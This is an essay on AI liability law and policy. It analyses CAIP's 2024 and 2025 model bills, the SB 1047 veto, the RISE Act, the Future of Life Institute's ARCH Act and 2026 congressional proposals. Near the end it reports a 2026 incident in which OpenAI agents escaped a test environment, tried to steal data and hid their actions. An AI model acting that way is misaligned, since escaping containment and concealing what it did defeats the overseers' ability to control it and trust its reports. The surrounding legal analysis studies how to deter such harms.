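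*There's No Middle Ground for Gov. Newsom on AI Safety* (2024), which CAIP published on September 24, was mostly about politics. It accused large technology companies of pressuring Governor Gavin Newsom through campaign donations, and noted that Amazon, Google and Meta sponsored NetChoice, a trade group that opposed the bill. It dismissed the five AI bills Newsom had already signed, because none dealt with catastrophic risks. It called the arguments against SB 1047 "easily refuted" but answered only the complaint that the bill ignored issues such as privacy and intellectual property. NetChoice (2024) and its allies had made a different argument, that the bill should have regulated the misuse of models rather than their development.

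Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He said it was too broad because it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system, and he wanted future legislation to focus on AI in high-risk settings, as Fortune (2024) reported.

Green-Lowe called the veto "a missed opportunity to lead on this critical issue" in *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024). He noted that OpenAI could not rule out catastrophic harm from its newest model, o1-preview, and warned that the next year's models would be more dangerous. The statement praised the bill's "accountability measures" and gave safety protocols and the ability to shut a system down as examples, but did not include the ability to sue among them.

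In *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re: SB 1047* (October 15, 2024), Green-Lowe rejected regulating AI only in high-risk settings, because a general-purpose model does not stay in one setting. A model designed to translate documents could end up controlling a power grid. He agreed with the newspaper that federal rules would be better, but thought states could not wait for Congress.

In *California Legislators Not Equipped to Rework AI Law*, Hodan Omaar (2024) responded to the same editorial from the opposite side, arguing that legislators did not yet know enough about how AI causes harm to write effective rules, however much they revised the wording. Liability is one possible answer to her objection, because it makes developers pay for harm without requiring legislators to choose the right precautions in advance. Green-Lowe later made a similar argument about the limits of government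 knowledge, but not in this letter.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Its title is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

### Does liability slow innovation?

Critics of SB 1047 warned that it would slow AI research and make it harder for newcomers to compete. A coalition letter quoted in the Chamber of Progress's *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* predicted "a chilling effect on AI research and development". After the veto, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, "not big tech", dominate the field, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

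Green-Lowe's writings on the bill do not address whether liability itself has this effect. Weil does, and he calls the effect the strongest argument against strict liability. He answers that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable to build, and society is better off without one that does more harm than good.

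This is wrong because developers don't capture all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion to society and is expected to cause $300 million in harm. Its developer earns only $200 million, because most of the value goes to users and to people who learn from its methods. Society would gain $700 million from the release, but under strict liability the developer would lose $100 million, so it would not release the model. Under a reasonable care standard, it could release the model and keep its profit as long as it was careful.

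Having no liability leads to the opposite error. A second model is worth only $250 million to society and also causes $300 million in expected harm. If its developer earns $200 million and pays for none of the harm, it will release the model even though society loses $50 million.

So Weil's answer is incomplete, but the objection is not a good reason to shield developers from liability. That protection is worth the most to the developers that cause the most harm, which are not necessarily the ones that create the most benefits without being paid for them. Research grants or tax credits could reward those benefits more directly, and developers would still have a reason to prevent harm.

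SB 1047's $100 million threshold is a good answer to the claim that the bill would burden startups directly, though a weaker one for startups that build on free models released by larger companies. Weil conceded that the bill might "substantially" inhibit open-source development, but thought the danger of putting powerful models in the wrong hands justified this.

Liability alone could even favor small firms, because a startup has much less to lose in a lawsuit than a company like Google. Weil wanted SB 1047 to require insurance, and CAIP's own bill had allowed regulators to require it. An insurance requirement would reduce the startup's advantage, but a small developer would also have to find an insurer before it could release a potentially dangerous model.

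## The 2025 model bill and the newer proposals to shield developers

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) rewrote its model bill for a Republican-controlled Congress and released it on April 29 as the Responsible AI Act of 2025. Green-Lowe described it as more "Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. A developer would need an independent auditor to certify that its safeguards could prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. CAIP admitted that the bill was ambitious compared with what Congress was discussing, but called it "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity.

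### What changed in the liability rules

In *Center for AI Policy Unveils Model Legislation to Regulate Frontier AI Systems*, the Center for AI Policy (2025) said the bill would address legal loopholes by "articulating a standard of care" and setting clear liability rules. It didn't list the loopholes, but one is probably the difficulty of proving what a careful developer should have done. A statutory standard would give plaintiffs something to cite. The bill also kept joint and several liability for catastrophes that model developers, plug-in developers and end users all contribute to, which would close the "delegating" loophole that worried Green-Lowe.

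The bill would also have let the federal government sue when AI models "create major security risks". Read literally, that wording allows a suit before anyone is hurt, which ordinary tort law does not. This may be the most valuable part of the package for a group worried about catastrophes, since a suit after one could come too late.

The bill gave injured people much less. Green-Lowe wrote that groups could sue for compensation only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damages. If an AI system cost 10,000 people $90,000 each, their losses would total $900 million and they could not sue under the bill. The threshold is even harder to reach when the main harm is death. If "tangible" damages include lost earnings but not grief, a disaster that killed 300 people with $2 million each in future earnings would cause only $600 million in damages. Victims whose losses fell below the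 threshold would have had to rely on ordinary tort law.

A separate threshold exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. The bill also exempted those that built narrow AI with limited applications. These exemptions protected startups, but a developer that spent $900 million would have been exempt even if its model caused $50 billion in damage. The new office could have updated the bill's technical thresholds as algorithms became more efficient, which would have helped if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

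CAIP also promised compensation for "innocent parties" when the government intervened in an AI emergency, probably meaning people such as the customers of a data center that officials had shut down. CAIP did not say whether the government or the developer would pay. Green-Lowe worried that without a plan, officials might hesitate too long or overreact by nationalizing all advanced AI. Compensation could make it easier for officials to act quickly, but it would deter developers only if they had to fund it.

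The 2025 bill therefore kept joint and several liability from the 2024 bill, as well as suits by the government and, in a much narrower form, suits by victims. It is unclear whether it also kept strict liability and punitive damages, because neither CAIP's announcement nor Green-Lowe's account mentions them. The phrase "standard of care" suggests negligence, but it doesn't rule out strict liability, since the 2024 bill combined a duty of care with strict liability.

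### "Regardless of the danger"

Green-Lowe said in the announcement that under current law, companies could deploy any AI model "regardless of the danger it creates for public safety". He was right that no federal law required a developer to test a model or get permission before releasing it. But developers already owed the public a duty of reasonable care, and a court could find that releasing a dangerous model breached that duty. The following month, the judge in *Garcia* let a negligence claim over a released chatbot proceed.

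In his appeal for donations that May, he made the narrower claim that it was "100% legal" to make an AI that might try to become superintelligent and take over the world's economy, and that no federal law required developers to guard against existential risks. Tort law is a poor answer to this because nobody can sue until the harm has happened. The claim is therefore a good argument for permits, but it understates how much liability developers already faced. Politicians soon proposed shielding developers from liability, which would have been pointless if developers could already release anything without legal consequences.

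### The end of CAIP

When Green-Lowe made the appeal, CAIP had about $150,000 in reserve and was spending about $133,000 a month. He said that several funders had turned the group down without offering specific criticisms. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that CAIP had shut down by early June for lack of funding.

A former staff member blamed both CAIP and its funders in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*. The group had hired too quickly, lacked clear direction and lost two founding team members early. Funders also set a very high bar for advocacy, which received less than 3 percent of the money spent on AI safety. The writer considered the model legislation one of the biggest losses, because no other advocacy group seemed to be drafting laws that could substantially reduce the risk.

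Green-Lowe then wrote a series of posts urging donors to shift money from research to advocacy, and later joined MATS. His known writings on liability predate the proposed shields discussed below, and CAIP closed before the first of these proposals reached Congress. The comparisons that follow therefore apply the rules in CAIP's bills rather than any view he has stated.

### The RISE Act

On June 12, 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill to protect AI developers when professionals use their products. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to pair a conditional liability shield with a transparency mandate.

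The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, applies to errors that occur when a "learned professional" uses AI to serve a client. The professional must hold a license, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment. Doctors and lawyers are obvious examples. The developer would be immune from civil liability if it did three things:

- published a model card, which describes the product's training data, tests, intended uses and limitations;
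- published the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including hidden system prompts and any guiding document used in training;
- gave professionals clear documentation of known limitations and ways the product could fail.

The developer could remove trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and it would have to justify each redaction in writing. The shield would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. The bill would override state claims that fell within the shield, but not claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

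Suppose a hospital's AI tool misses a tumor because its developer tested it carelessly, a radiologist reasonably relies on the result, and the patient suffers $2 million in harm. Under ordinary negligence law, the patient could sue the developer. Under the RISE Act, the developer would owe nothing if it had made the required disclosures and had not been reckless. The radiologist was careful and would owe nothing either, so the patient would bear the whole loss.

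The shield also applies to claims by third parties. If a licensed engineer relied on a faulty AI calculation and a bridge collapsed, the drivers on it would lose their claims against the developer, even though none of them had hired the engineer or agreed to rely on AI.

CAIP's 2024 bill would have made a covered developer strictly liable in both cases unless the bona fide error exception applied. Its 2025 bill would have left the patient to rely on ordinary tort law, because the loss was far below the $1 billion needed for a private suit under that bill.

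The disclosure requirements are valuable because a doctor who knows how a tool fails can use it more safely, and a developer usually knows more about those failures than its customers do. But the bill protects developers from suits over the carelessness that negligence law is meant to deter. Its definition of an error includes false or misleading output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm".

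The bill also gives developers a reason not to look too hard for problems. A developer must update its documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new way its product can fail. If it misses the deadline, it loses the shield only when the delay causes harm. A developer that never looks for such failures has nothing to disclose, though a court might call extreme indifference reckless.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The American Institute of Physics's tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

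### Shields for catastrophes and misuse

OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would shield frontier developers from liability for very large harms if they met certain conditions. This is nearly the reverse of CAIP's 2025 bill, under which victims could sue once a disaster was big enough. Under the Illinois bill, victims of a small accident could still sue, but victims of a catastrophe could not if the developer had met the conditions. CAIP's 2024 bill would have let both groups sue.

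A developer has some reason to want this protection, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt it. But bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, and a shield would lower that limit for the disasters Green-Lowe most wanted developers to prevent.

On March 20, 2026, the Trump administration released a legislative framework for AI, which the law firm Lowenstein describes in *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026). The administration mainly asked Congress to replace the growing body of state AI rules with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It also asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers when a third party uses their models to break the law.

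How far that would go depends on whether damages count as a penalty. A ban on state fines alone would leave victims free to sue. If the ban also covered damages, someone whose savings a criminal stole with the help of an AI model could sue the criminal but not the developer, even if the developer had ignored an obvious danger. By contrast, CAIP's 2024 bill made developers strictly liable, and its 2025 bill applied joint and several liability to catastrophes that end users had helped cause, so a developer might have had to pay a criminal's share of the damages.

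The framework was a set of requests to Congress and did not itself change anyone's right to sue. Another draft from the same week, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would also have overridden most state AI laws. But according to The Fulcrum, it would have created a federal duty of care for chatbot developers and required yearly outside audits of high-risk systems. A federal law can therefore override state laws without shielding developers from liability, as long as it lets victims sue.

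### The case for protection

Kevin Frazier makes one of the clearest arguments for caution in his AI Frontiers article *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. He warns that courts are inexperienced with AI and that suits in different states could produce conflicting rules. Courts have already disagreed about whether software is a product and how far Section 230 extends. A developer that sells one model nationwide can't easily build a different version for each court.

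This is a good argument for a national rule but a weak one for a shield, because Congress could make the law uniform by either imposing liability or removing it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and so allow product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. That would settle whether AI systems are products, which the *Garcia* judge had to decide without much precedent, but juries would still have to decide whether a particular design was defective.

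Supporters of limits also worry about cost. The Fulcrum reports that many people in the administration and the technology industry think developers could not afford to answer for every way people use their tools. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* adds that heavier penalties for using AI would discourage adoption and favor large organizations over startups and nonprofits. It cites Colorado's AI law, which gives an organization that completes the required steps only a presumption that it took reasonable care, which a plaintiff can rebut.

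AEI's objection is stronger against laws that burden employers, hospitals and landlords than against CAIP's 2025 bill, which exempted all but the largest developers. A small clinic that uses AI can do little to inspect the model. Making the clinic pay for the model's defects could discourage it from using a helpful tool, but making the developer pay would have that effect only if the developer raised its prices or withdrew the product.

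Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, drafted a federal bill that tries to keep liability while limiting state regulation. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposes transparency for frontier systems and a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules. Another stated purpose is to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way of holding developers accountable. On lawsuits, Ball's draft is thus closer to CAIP's position than to the RISE Act, although it would restrict the kind of state safety rules that CAIP supported in California.

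The RISE Act offers developers protection as a reward for disclosure, and other proposals would offer it for certification by an outside body. A developer that would never volunteer for an audit might accept one in exchange for immunity. This could work well if the auditor catches most of the serious dangers, but if it misses one, the developer has little financial reason to correct the mistake. CAIP's 2025 bill also used audits, but a developer that passed one would still have been liable.

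### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published model bills for state legislatures. Its strict liability bill, the ARCH Act, is the closest successor to CAIP's 2024 liability rules:

| | CAIP, 2024 | CAIP, 2025 | ARCH Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Main duties begin at 10²⁴ operations | At least $1 billion spent on training | More than 10²⁶ operations (suggested) |
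| Strict liability | Yes, except for bona fide error | Not stated | Yes |
| Joint and several liability | Yes | Yes, for catastrophes | Yes, among frontier developers |
| Minimum harm for private suits | None reported | $1 billion in tangible damages | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or major disruption of infrastructure |
| Punitive damages | Yes | Not stated | No separate provision |
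| Open models | Openness is no defense | Not stated | Foreseeable harm for five years |
| Approval before release | Permits | Permits based on audits | None |

The ARCH Act's harm thresholds are better designed than the one in CAIP's 2025 bill. A disaster that killed 300 people would qualify regardless of the victims' future earnings, and smaller accidents within a year could be counted together. Someone who lost a relative in an accident that killed only five people would still have to rely on ordinary law, which the Future of Life Institute expressly preserves.

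The two groups also differ on who should share the loss. CAIP wanted the developer, the plug-in maker and the user to be jointly liable. The ARCH Act puts the entire catastrophic loss on frontier developers and exempts independent businesses, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users, though an exempt business could still be sued for negligence. A developer that paid could recover part of the money from other frontier developers that helped build the model, according to how much each contributed.

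The institute's reason is that developers use contracts to push liability onto businesses with limited ability to test the models. This directly answers the RISE Act, which relies on professionals to judge tools they didn't build, and also addresses AEI's concern about discouraging adoption. But the ARCH Act may go too far when a business removes safeguards or ignores clear warnings. Unless that business is itself a frontier developer, the model's developer would have to pay victims in full, with no right under the Act to recover any of the money from the business.

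The Future of Life Institute's one-page summary of the bill (2026) also lists class actions, a ban on forced arbitration and six years to sue after an injury is discovered. These details matter because a right to sue is of little use to someone who gave it up by accepting a chatbot's terms of service. State attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation. That amount would hardly deter a large developer, but the cap does not apply to compensation for victims or to penalties for disrupting critical infrastructure.

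A second bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would designate frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would list factors for deciding whether a model is defective, which could help judges who lack technical expertise. It would also authorize joint and several liability across the companies that build and supply AI. On this point, it is closer to CAIP's approach than the ARCH Act is.

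A state that passed both bills would have much stronger liability rules than current law provides, but without permits it would still have no way to address disasters too large for any developer to pay for.

### The push in Congress

In September 2026 senators began negotiating a federal duty of care. The plan would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which republished a Reuters report. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar were discussing the plan, which would also block states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Reuters thought the plan was unlikely to pass because President Trump had said existing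 powers were adequate.

This resembles the audits in CAIP's 2025 bill more than its liability rules. Victims get no compensation from a duty that only the commerce secretary enforces, and they could end up worse off if the same law overrode state tort claims. The report did not establish whether the proposal would override those claims.

Other senators focused on lawsuits and prosecutions. At a hearing on September 30, they discussed an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and hid what they had done. The Hugging Face incident, named after the AI company, closely resembles the scenario of an escaped computer worm that van der Merwe and colleagues imagined two years earlier. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that current law makes it hard to assign responsibility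 for an agent's hacking when no human intended it (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. By 葉's account, it would apply two different tests:

- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.
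- A developer would be liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

Both could face civil and criminal liability, as Graham (2026) also reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

For developers, the civil part is essentially a negligence rule. A developer that adopted reasonable safeguards would not be liable even if its agents caused enormous damage, whereas CAIP's 2024 bill would have made it pay. The criminal part is harsher than anything in ordinary tort law, and "should have known" is a low standard for sending someone to prison. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, the senators argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Green-Lowe made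 the same argument about catastrophes in general, while the bill covers only hacking.

Hawley also wanted AI developers to face product liability standards, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. His support for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

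On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). People who never used or bought an AI system are the most likely victims of a rogue agent, and they have no contract with its developer to rely on. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

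After winning both chambers of Congress in the November elections, Democrats were preparing bills on independent testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They take control in January 2027, but any bill will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
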